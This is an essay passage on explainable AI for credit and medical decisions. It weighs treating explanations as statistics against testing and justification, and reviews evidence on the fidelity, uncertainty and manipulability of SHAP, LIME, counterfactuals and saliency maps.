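Bordt and colleagues think people should ask which specific questions they can answer with a model or statistic, instead of whether it counts as interpretable. They doubt that any single statistic could capture something as broad as trust. If they are right, a rule that decisions must be "explainable" is incomplete until it specifies which questions the explanation has to answer. Otherwise, a bank could satisfy the rule by giving an applicant SHAP values when the applicant wanted to know what to change.

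They also argue that anyone who cares about a property should measure it directly. A regulator worried about discrimination should therefore ask for approval rates by group instead of inferring them from explanations. The regulator would need those rates even if the model were interpretable. Explanations might then help the bank find out why its model is unfair.

Treating explanations as statistics also means that most of them are for experts. Bordt and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they say people can understand without special training. That may be slightly optimistic, since an applicant could still take "a debt ratio of 20 per cent" as advice on becoming a better borrower. For other methods, the person affected by the decision would need help from someone like the free experts Vredenburgh proposes. An ombudsman or court can hire a statistician, so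 these explanations may be more useful to a forum that judges the bank than to the applicant.

### How certain an explanation is

Statisticians usually report how uncertain an estimate is, and recent work tries to do the same for explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it involved so many comparisons that some looked significant by chance.

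The paper reports similar results for neural networks. It took a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and searched its internal activity for signs that it could distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the search found many. As a safeguard, the paper proposes running the same explanation method on randomised versions of the model and checking that the real model gives a clearly different result. As few as 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

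Suppose the bank reports a SHAP share of −0.25 for income. Part of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the calculation, because software usually runs the model on only a sample of altered applications. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) puts a 90 per cent interval around each feature's share in LIME-style explanations. Its method chooses the altered applications that would be most informative, and gives narrower intervals than two earlier methods on German credit data. A bank can reduce this uncertainty by running its model on more altered applications.

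It cannot do the same about its choice of past borrowers, since a model fitted to other records would have been different. For explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) derives intervals for the height of each curve and for single predictions. It also gives intervals for what a new model, fitted to independent records, would predict. These are wider by a factor of √2, because both models vary. If the interval for a single prediction is ±0.2 on the log-odds scale, the interval for the new model's prediction is about ±0.28. The new model would probably also refuse an applicant with a score of −0.5, but it might well approve one with a score of −0.1. Lazar wants deployers to disclose this kind of fragility.

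Intervals for a feature's importance are easy to get wrong. Analysts often refit a model on many random subsets of the same data to see how much the importance varies. These subsets overlap, so the results are less independent than they look, and intervals that ignore this are too narrow. The software package *xplainfi* (2026) offers a correction that widens them, though even the corrected intervals are imperfect.

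Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how much explanations change in this way. They refitted popular methods on 100 random splits of public datasets and compared each method's feature rankings. The rankings were notably less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable rankings. Simple models were not always more stable than complex ones. These findings are evidence against Breiman's view that accuracy brings reliable information, but they are not decisive, because if two features can replace each other, as in the hepatitis data, their ranks may swap whenever the data change, even though the model relies on the same information.

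Readers also need to know whether an interval describes actual outcomes or a model. Whitehouse and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values, for which they say no method existed. Their intervals describe how features relate to actual outcomes, such as repayment, and not any particular lender's model, so they could not help to explain a refusal. *φ-Table* (2025) instead describes the model. It picks features by their SHAP values, fits a regression to the model's outputs, and reports the coefficients with standard errors and p-values. A tiny p-value for income is evidence that the model's output varies with income, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence about borrowers.

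A confidence interval for an explanation does not account for the choice of question the explanation answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the most serious problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit a model equally well, which better estimates of uncertainty do not solve. It recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. It also argues that Bordt and colleagues need to go further, because descriptive statistics cannot support claims about what a component inside a network does. Testing such a claim requires changing the component and observing the effect. This objection applies less to a bank that explains its decisions through inputs and outputs, because the bank makes no claims about components.

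### Answering the person who asks why

Bordt and colleagues say the main alternative to their view is that explanations of models should resemble the ones people give for their own behaviour. An explanation would then answer somebody's why-question, and people could come to understand a model much as they understand a colleague who explains a decision. A supporter of this alternative could object that a list of statistics leaves the applicant to work out the answer. Bordt and colleagues reply that human and algorithmic explanations are only superficially alike, and they suspect that the word "explanation" has led researchers to expect too much.

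The two sides agree more than this suggests. Bordt and colleagues' test starts from questions people actually ask, and they agree with much of the research on designing explanations around users. Miller found that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. This is a good reason to choose a counterfactual over SHAP shares, but both are statistics.

They differ more over what the applicant can expect to learn. An applicant who asks the bank "why?" may want the bank's reasons, which is the kind of answer Jongepier and Keymolen call for. Those reasons are not part of the function f, so no statistic of f can supply them. If the loan officer answers that people with such debts often default, an ombudsman can check that against the bank's repayment records without any explanation of the model.

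## The case for testing and justification instead of explanation

An ombudsman can check a lending decision without explaining the model, by comparing the loan officer's reasons with the bank's repayment records. Several philosophers and legal scholars think people should approach opaque models in a similar way. In their view, a bank has to show that its model works and that it has good reasons for using it, and it can do both without describing how the model arrives at a score. They disagree about how widely this approach applies, and some would still keep opaque models out of lending.

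### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation comes from the harm an action may do, so ethical codes should attach the requirement to the decision rather than to the person or system that makes it. Parents will want a girl to explain why she hit her brother, but nobody minds if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a clerk or a model refused it, but a locked credit card doesn't, because the customer can confirm the suspicious payment and unlock the card.

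A rule that all AI must be explainable would also exclude useful tools. Robbins's example is software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. Robbins admits an exception in a footnote, since operators may come to rely on the software and miss cases they would once have noticed. This deserves more than a footnote, because it means we can't tell from the software's accuracy alone how many callers it helps.

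Robbins argues that machine learning is unnecessary for decisions that do need explaining. Suppose an explanation method reports that the bank's model refused an applicant for being short and living in a mainly black neighbourhood. The loan officer overrules the model because those grounds are unacceptable. But an officer who knows which grounds are acceptable could have listed them for a programmer, and the bank would not have needed machine learning. Robbins concludes that if the bank automates such decisions, it should use only rules that people have written.

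Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which facts should count without knowing how much each should count. Staff at a law school might agree to admit students on their college grades and entrance test scores alone, and still need past data to find how best to combine them. Similarly, the bank's staff can agree that income and debts matter, but they can learn only from its records that a point of debt ratio offsets 2,000 euros of income. The officer may also recognise that height is a bad reason without being able to list every good reason.

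The catch is therefore a problem for opaque models, but not for every model fitted to data. If the bank already knows which features it can defend, it can fit a readable formula to them, and any accuracy an opaque model adds comes from patterns that nobody has approved.

### Outputs that someone can check

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) separates outputs that people can verify from outputs they can't. If a model classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right. The doctor then has no ethical need to know which feature of the mole's edge led to the classification, though a researcher might find it interesting. But no test can show that a hiring model chose the best candidate. Even if the new employee does well, somebody the model rejected might have done better.

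Robbins treats loan refusals as unverifiable too. To accept or reject such an output, people have to judge the grounds for it, and Robbins doubts that post-hoc explanations can reveal them. The model may rely on a combination of features that acts as a proxy for race without anyone recognising it. Using a second method to find the grounds is like having outsiders guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without letting them speak to the committee. Robbins advises against opaque models wherever people need to understand the grounds. Rudin reaches the same conclusion through a different argument.

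The two groups are less distinct than this suggests. Doctors biopsy the moles a model flags but not those it passes as harmless, so a missed cancer can stay hidden for a long time. Conversely, a bank finds out whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have. Both could check the missing outcomes, but only by following up cases they would normally close because of the model's output. The bank, for example, could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

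### What medicine does without explanations

Medicine has long relied on checks of this kind. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed it was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

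London concludes that a tested result matters more than an explanation where people know little about causes, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". London also wants more evidence than good performance on old records before people trust a model. Regulators would limit each model to the task it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. In London's view, developers should test the model on data from several places to find where its accuracy drops, then compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards.

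A Swedish trial of breast screening is an example of such testing. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that using AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44 per cent.

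The other cancers were found between screenings. They correspond to the moles that a model wrongly classifies as harmless, and the trial could count them because it followed the women whatever their scores. They were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lack of significance matters because a higher detection rate can also come from finding cancers that would never have made anyone ill. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can do less reading without missing more cancers, but weaker evidence that women's health improves.

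Nobody had to follow the AI's calculations to learn this. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not support letting AI read mammograms alone. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) make a similar distinction in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. After reviewing the arguments on both sides, they find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but they don't think it extends to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

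Some bioethicists turn London's phrase around and argue that a preference for accurate opaque models could be the lethal prejudice. They reason that patients benefit from a diagnosis only if doctors interpret it well, so a less accurate model that doctors understand may do more good. That may be true of some models, and a trial can settle whether it is by giving one group of doctors the understandable model and another group the opaque one.

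### Justifying the decision instead

A trial can show what a model achieves, but somebody still has to argue that the result is worth having and that the method is acceptable. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as avoiding discrimination or being able to justify a decision. Calling opacity "the problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem and distracts people from other solutions. Pedeferri (2021) reports in *Against Interpretability* that Krishnan also says a causal account of a neural network does not justify its output, just as a person who describes their neurons firing has not given a reason for their answer. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability, but mainly insists that people name the goal first, much as Bordt and colleagues advise measuring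 discrimination directly.

Babic and colleagues go further and propose a replacement, based on their distinction between motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who donates blood because he wants to know whether he has an infection and expects the blood service to test for it. This motive explains his donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Babic and colleagues think post-hoc methods supply normative reasons at most, so they want people to stop asking for motivating reasons and demand good reasons for the decision instead.

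For a patient low in the queue for a kidney, such reasons would include how much the patient needs the organ, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how much others in the queue would gain. They would also include limits, such as a rule that race must never count. People have to supply and defend these reasons, because no algorithm can settle which moral principles to adopt. Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a model nobody can explain if it is reliable and its use is justifiable.

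They compare this with an appeal, in which an American court examines the reasons a trial judge gave and usually ignores whatever else may have moved the judge. But they admit that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, which weakens the comparison, because a model's hidden reliance on race is more like a bribe than like a judge's mood. Robbins gives the example of a dangerous prisoner whom an algorithm labels high-risk because of race. The label is correct, but the decision is still unacceptable. Even the rule that race must never count in the kidney queue is about how the decision is made, so nobody can show that a hospital followed it just by giving good reasons for the patient's place.

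A lawyer's version of the argument keeps explanation and adds justification. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reaches a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they defend it to others. Górski places technical explanations in the context of discovery, and argues that banks that send them to consumers create a "regulatory fiction", because they comply with the law on paper while the applicant learns nothing useful. Górski proposes that the right to explanation in EU consumer credit law should include a legal justification, which is an argument that sets out and connects the facts of the case, the relevant law and the contract terms.

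A Polish court that relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should have a similar duty to give reasons. A refused applicant would get a letter that they or an ombudsman could dispute point by point. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft these letters, with a layer of expert rules to guard against false statements. The danger is that a well-written letter could defend the refusal by citing the applicant's debts when the score had depended mostly on something else.

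### Are people any easier to understand?

People give misleading reasons too. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The argument is that human decision-makers are about as opaque as a neural network, and since people accept them anyway, they should accept models that are no worse.

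Psychologists whose research is described in The Psychologist add that holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people may harm society when the algorithms are more accurate than the people they replace. According to the magazine, this condition is important, and someone has to show that it holds in each field. The charge of a double standard also does not apply to anyone who, like Robbins, demands an explanation for every refused loan, whether a person or an algorithm refuses it.

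Other philosophers accept that they apply a double standard and defend it. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Lending may well be one of them, because of its scale. A flaw in a bank's model affects every applicant, while a loan officer's prejudice affects only the people that officer sees. Those people can also ask to see a colleague, whereas rerunning the model gives the same answer.

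Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, challenges the first step of the argument. People who give reasons for a decision often then regulate what they think and do to fit those reasons. A loan officer who has told one applicant that a debt ratio of 25 per cent is too high will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with the same debts. Even if the reason was a rationalisation when the officer gave it, it becomes a more accurate guide to what the officer will do. A LIME explanation has no such effect on the model. Peters warns that it may therefore mislead people, because they are used to explanations that commit the person giving them to act accordingly.

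This is a better answer than insisting that people know their own minds, but it applies to the model and not to the bank. A bank that publishes its reasons can commit itself to them by testing whether its model refuses people with high debts and approves similar people without them, and changing the model if it doesn't. Justification therefore needs what Peters describes but doesn't automatically have it, because the bank's reasons don't constrain anything unless the bank checks its model against them.

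### What tests can miss

A model can pass a test and still be dangerous. In a well-known medical case, researchers led by Rich Caruana trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed that treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

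London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, which was all its data could support. Deciding who needs care is a different task, and nobody had tested the network for it. This is right, but someone first had to notice that the tasks were different, and the researchers noticed because they saw how asthma affected the prediction. A trial of the new use could also have exposed the problem, but only by withholding intensive care from patients with asthma.

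Testing can also miss shortcuts if the test cases contain the same shortcut as the training data. The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers did well on new posts, and only the test on websites exposed the fault. That test needed no explanation, but it is hard to know which second test to run, and a list of the words the classifier relied on can suggest one. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* gives two reasons to worry about opacity in medicine. Opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model will work in new settings, which is the problem here, and harder for doctors and machines to decide well together. The Swedish trial does not show whether the model it tested would work in a country with different scanners or a different population.

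Testing is often better than explanation for detecting discrimination. Models that classify moles have done worse on dark skin. Robbins observes that this is a fault of performance, since the model does not count dark skin as a reason for calling a mole harmless. An explanation of a single classification would not reveal the fault, and neither would an overall accuracy figure. If a model catches 95 per cent of cancers in 900 cancer patients with light skin and 60 per cent in 100 with dark skin, it still catches 91.5 per cent overall.

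Separate figures for each group would show the gap if the groups were large enough. Even with about 106,000 women, the Swedish trial could not establish whether a 12 per cent difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was due to chance. It would have been very unlikely to detect a difference of that size within a small minority.

A test can find a gap between groups without showing whether the gap is justified. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. The rule may still be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure of sickness misses serious illness in black patients. Someone has to investigate the measure to find out which is true, and that is a small step back towards explaining how the decisions are made.

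### The person a sound model misjudges

Even a model that passes every test will be wrong about some people. The bank's original formula gave the refused applicant a 0.38 probability of repaying. Suppose the bank lends to 200 randomly chosen applicants with that score, and 76 of them, exactly 38 per cent, repay. The scores are then accurate, and the bank's losses on the other 124 may well justify its threshold. But once the bank goes back to refusing such applicants, 38 in every 100 of those it refuses would have repaid.

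Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, argue that these refusals are justified too. If a model serves a justifiable goal to a justifiable degree, and the deployer uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They base this on John Rawls's idea of procedural justice, treating the algorithm as an institution. Smart, James and colleagues, in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, also suspect that complaints about inscrutable models may be misplaced, but they don't think a reliable process is sufficient. They distinguish moral justification from epistemic justification, which concerns whether people have good grounds to believe an output.

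The procedural argument is persuasive for applicants whose records looked just like those of people who default, because the bank couldn't tell them apart and explaining the score would not have helped. The argument is much weaker for the kind of case Buijsman raises, such as an applicant whose car loan ends next month. This applicant can't object without knowing that the decision was based on debts, and can't learn that from the bank's test results, however good they are.

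Babic and colleagues think a patient who is refused scarce treatment may have a right to a justification, whereas nobody needs one for each trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they might lodge an appeal. A justification commits the decision-maker to a statement that others can challenge, and it shows respect for the person who lost out. Babic and colleagues also warn that organisations might use justifications merely to placate people.

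Under this scheme, the refused applicant could ask the bank to justify its threshold and its use of debts. But to tell whether that justification applies to their own case, they would need to know whether their debts determined the outcome, and with an opaque model that requires some kind of explanation. A simple counterfactual about the debt ratio might be enough, if an ombudsman had run the model to confirm it.

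## Do explanation methods describe the model correctly?

Feature shares are harder for an ombudsman to check than counterfactual explanations. Supporters of interpretable models also disagree with supporters of post-hoc explanation about whether the shares describe the model correctly. One difficulty is that the shares depend on a choice made outside the model, because SHAP compares an applicant with a reference group that someone has to pick.

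The bank's opaque model gave the refused applicant a 0.20 probability of repayment. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, income had a share of −0.25 and the debt ratio a share of −0.15. But the bank could just as reasonably compare the applicant with the people it approved, since the applicant wants to know why those people got loans.

| What you know about the applicant | Average output, all applicants | Average output, approved applicants |
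|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Income only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Debt ratio only | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Income's share | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Debt ratio's share | −0.15 | −0.40 |

With approved applicants as the baseline, learning the income first lowers the average by 0.15, and then learning the debt ratio lowers it by another 0.45. In the other order, the debt ratio lowers it by 0.35 and income by another 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives −0.20 for income and −0.40 for the debt ratio.

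The main reason for the refusal is now debt instead of income, although the model is the same and both calculations are correct. The applicant might look for better-paid work after reading one explanation and pay off a loan after reading the other, but neither explanation shows whether that would be enough to change the decision.

### Fidelity without an answer key

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) divides fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches the model, into three conditions. An explanation should name only features that influence the output, leave out only features that don't, and cover everything the model took into account. If the bank mentions only the applicant's income, its explanation meets the first condition but not the other two.

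Anyone can check an explanation of the original loan formula by reading the formula. People want explanations of an opaque model because they don't know how it works, so they usually have nothing to compare the explanation with. One alternative is to remove the features listed as important in the explanation, refit the model and see how much worse it does. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. The refitted model is also a different model, and it may make up for the missing features by using others that correlate with them.

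Other checks are too easy to pass. For example, SHAP shares always add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average, so both columns of the table pass that check. Oh reports that researchers still dispute whether a single correct explanation exists. The comparison of the two reference groups suggests that there often isn't one until somebody has chosen the question it should answer.

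Sovrano and colleagues therefore relied on judgement. They took initial scores from ChatGPT and revised all of them after reviewing published evaluations. SHAP got 5 out of 5 for naming only features that matter and 5 for leaving out only those that don't, while LIME got 2 for each. The scores are meaningful only as comparisons between methods, and SHAP's are hard to reconcile with the fact that it can give a share of zero to a feature that made a difference.

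### What feature shares can't reveal

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and the bank has four applicants. It might have either of these models.

| Income | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 euros | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 30,000 euros | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 32,000 euros | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 60,000 euros | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one feature, the SHAP share is the model's output minus its average output. For an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, the share is −0.10 under both models. But earning 2,000 euros more would raise this applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, and nobody could tell from the share which model the bank has.

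Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the gap from the average. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients moves step by step from a baseline input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature.

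The theorem assumes that the reference group includes some cases outside the range of small changes the applicant is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range and to follow straight-line segments outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family has both. No rule for reading the shares is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing. For example, if a rule correctly identifies at least 70 per cent of rising models, it must also misclassify some falling model as rising at least 70 per cent of the time.

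This is a worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about any particular bank's model. For a linear model, a statistician who knows the averages can recover every coefficient from the shares. But the failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the share has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient and a suitable reference group.

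They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of tables (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and picked 20 test cases. Then they changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether someone who saw only the explanation could have predicted if raising the feature would raise the output, or if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. For Integrated Gradients, the choice of baseline made a difference, as the choice of reference group did for the loan applicant. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on tables, but on images they were no better than guessing.

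SHAP's defenders can object that the experiment misread the shares. It took a positive share to mean that raising the feature would help, but that rule fails even for the original loan formula, where income's share was −0.5 although more income always raises the score. This objection is harder to make against the theorem, which covers every way of reading the shares. People also make such inferences in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took shares near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

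Their own advice is to settle on a question and then run the model many times. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 5 per cent of its range ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. The regulator tries *n* random values within that range. If the output can change no faster than *L* per unit of the feature, the chance of catching a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

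where ε is the size of effect that counts and δ is the range. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a chance of about 92 per cent. Changing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features. A model made of decision trees breaks the assumption about *L*, since its output jumps at each threshold. For one feature, though, the bank can list the thresholds and run the model once in every gap between them.

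### How long an exact explanation takes

Some explanations would be exactly right if anyone could compute them. One example is a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. Under the original loan formula, neither income nor debt ratio alone is a sufficient reason for refusing the applicant who earns 30,000 euros, because a high enough income or low enough debts would have secured the loan. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 60 per cent, the ratio alone is a sufficient reason for refusal if no applicant earns more than 100,000 euros.

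Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) worked out in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* how hard it is to find such reasons. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can always stay within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
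|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of features is sufficient for one decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set for one decision | Easy | Hard | Probably harder still |
| Find the smallest set that is sufficient for every decision | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The results for decision trees are surprising, since people can read a small tree without help. A model has only one minimal set of features that is sufficient for all its decisions, but a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons. Imagine a bank that refuses anyone with at least ten of 20 warning signs, and an applicant who has all 20. Any ten of them are a sufficient reason for the refusal, so the bank could truthfully give the applicant any of 184,756 different lists.

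Explanations of additive models can also be hard to compute. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that SHAP shares of the score can be easy to compute while shares of the yes-or-no decision are hard. If the features are independent, each feature's share of the score depends only on its own curve. But the decision depends on whether the total passes a threshold, so each feature's share of the decision depends on all the features. When each feature has a short list of possible values, using coefficients with few digits removes this difficulty, which favours scoring sheets. When features vary continuously and the curves come from neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard.

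Researchers who look inside neural networks face a similar obstacle when they search for circuits, small groups of neurons that can reproduce some behaviour by themselves. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a circuit below a given size is hard even in shallow networks, and that settling for an approximate answer doesn't help. Finding a circuit that works for every input is probably harder than finding one for a single input, which may explain why some circuits match the network on the inputs researchers test but fail on others. An easy alternative is to find a circuit that may contain superfluous neurons but has at least one neuron whose removal is known to break it. Adolfi and colleagues think such compromises make the work worth continuing.

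Oh lists these results among the main criticisms of post-hoc methods, because they rule out strong guarantees of fidelity in all but restricted cases. Many lending models may fall within those cases. A model with 11 yes-or-no features has only 2,048 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. The results matter more for models that take in thousands of pixels or words.

### Tests that scramble the model

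*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised models to guard against chance findings. They can also show whether an explanation depends at all on the model it is meant to explain.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks memorised wrong answers and could only guess on new pictures. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because they produced clearly different maps for these networks. Guided backpropagation, which was popular for its crisp pictures, produced almost the same map however much of the network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients,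 the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were random, although the pattern of positive and negative shares had disappeared.

People who judged these maps by eye would have trusted some that had little to do with the model. But failing the test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures. Guided backpropagation passed in tasks where the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label.

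Passing the test proves even less. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier designed to show which patches of a picture it relies on. The maps changed a great deal when the weights were random, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could do that while still highlighting the wrong patches.

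### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. Other measures compare the order of the features, or whether each feature counts for or against the outcome. The researchers tested six methods on four datasets, with eight models ranging from logistic regression to deep networks, and found that the methods often disagreed. In a separate online study,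 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and had to say which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

LIME and SHAP compute different quantities, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. Of the 25 interviewees, 24 knew that the two methods' numbers were not directly comparable. The finding about users is more worrying, because a data scientist who picks a favourite method is also choosing which quantity to compute, probably without noticing.

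*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would reduce confusion for data scientists, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. A bank using this approach would still need to run the model on altered applications to find out whether the explanations had improved.

### When the explainer has something to lose

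A data scientist looking for faults in a model wants an accurate explanation of it, but a bank explaining why it rejected an applicant has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge, because the applicant might use it to dispute the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial.

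The bank chooses the post-hoc method, its settings and the reference group, and the applicant sees only the result. A bank that wanted to keep attention away from how it treats debts could compare everyone with all applicants instead of approved ones, and every number it reported would be correct. Organisations can even make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, concludes that post-hoc explanations cannot be used to certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way.

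A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the method and the reference group for all lenders. But the bank would still choose the model, and any incomplete explanation can omit something that matters. Outsiders also can't easily catch a misleading explanation. According to Bordt, Finck and colleagues, an examiner who sees only explanations and decisions can at most check whether the two are consistent, and one who can run the model would do better to test its decisions directly. They conclude that anyone who won't allow deployers this freedom has to forbid opaque models, and that whether such models are ever acceptable depends on how well outsiders can examine them.

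That is a strong argument against relying on the bank's own choice of feature shares, but a weaker one against relying on counterfactuals that an ombudsman has confirmed. The bank could still choose which true counterfactual to give, though the ombudsman could ask for others.

### What the evidence supports on each side

Supporters of interpretable models can claim that their approach avoids the problem of fidelity, since anyone who reads the loan formula sees the calculation itself. But some questions about a readable model can still be hard to answer, and reading it doesn't settle which reasons to mention. The argument from fidelity would be much weaker if outsiders could use post-hoc explanations to predict, nearly always correctly, how real lenders' models respond to altered applications. Critics could still object that the bank chooses what to report.

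Counterfactuals are the best-supported post-hoc explanations, and they are easy to check. Some evidence also supports using LIME on tabular data to predict the effects of small changes. SHAP shares are a poor guide to what an applicant should change. Justifying their use for that purpose would require showing that the models lenders actually fit lack the behaviour on which the impossibility theorem depends.

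The two reference groups support treating explanations as statistics, because the two sets of shares are answers to different questions and conflict only if you ignore the questions. Bilodeau and colleagues independently reached similar advice. Evidence that people drew the same wrong conclusions even when the bank clearly stated which question it had answered would count against this view.

Those who prefer testing can point out that repeated runs can show things that feature shares can't. But running the model on an altered version of one applicant's details produces a counterfactual explanation, so the two approaches partly overlap. A fair comparison would give two groups of auditors the same model, with the same hidden faults, and the same number of runs, but give explanations to only one group. If that group found more of the faults, testing alone would not be enough.

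The findings also matter for Vredenburgh's claim that post-hoc explanations cost little. Any estimate of the cost has to include making sure that an explanation is true, which can take thousands of runs, or more computation than anyone can carry out.

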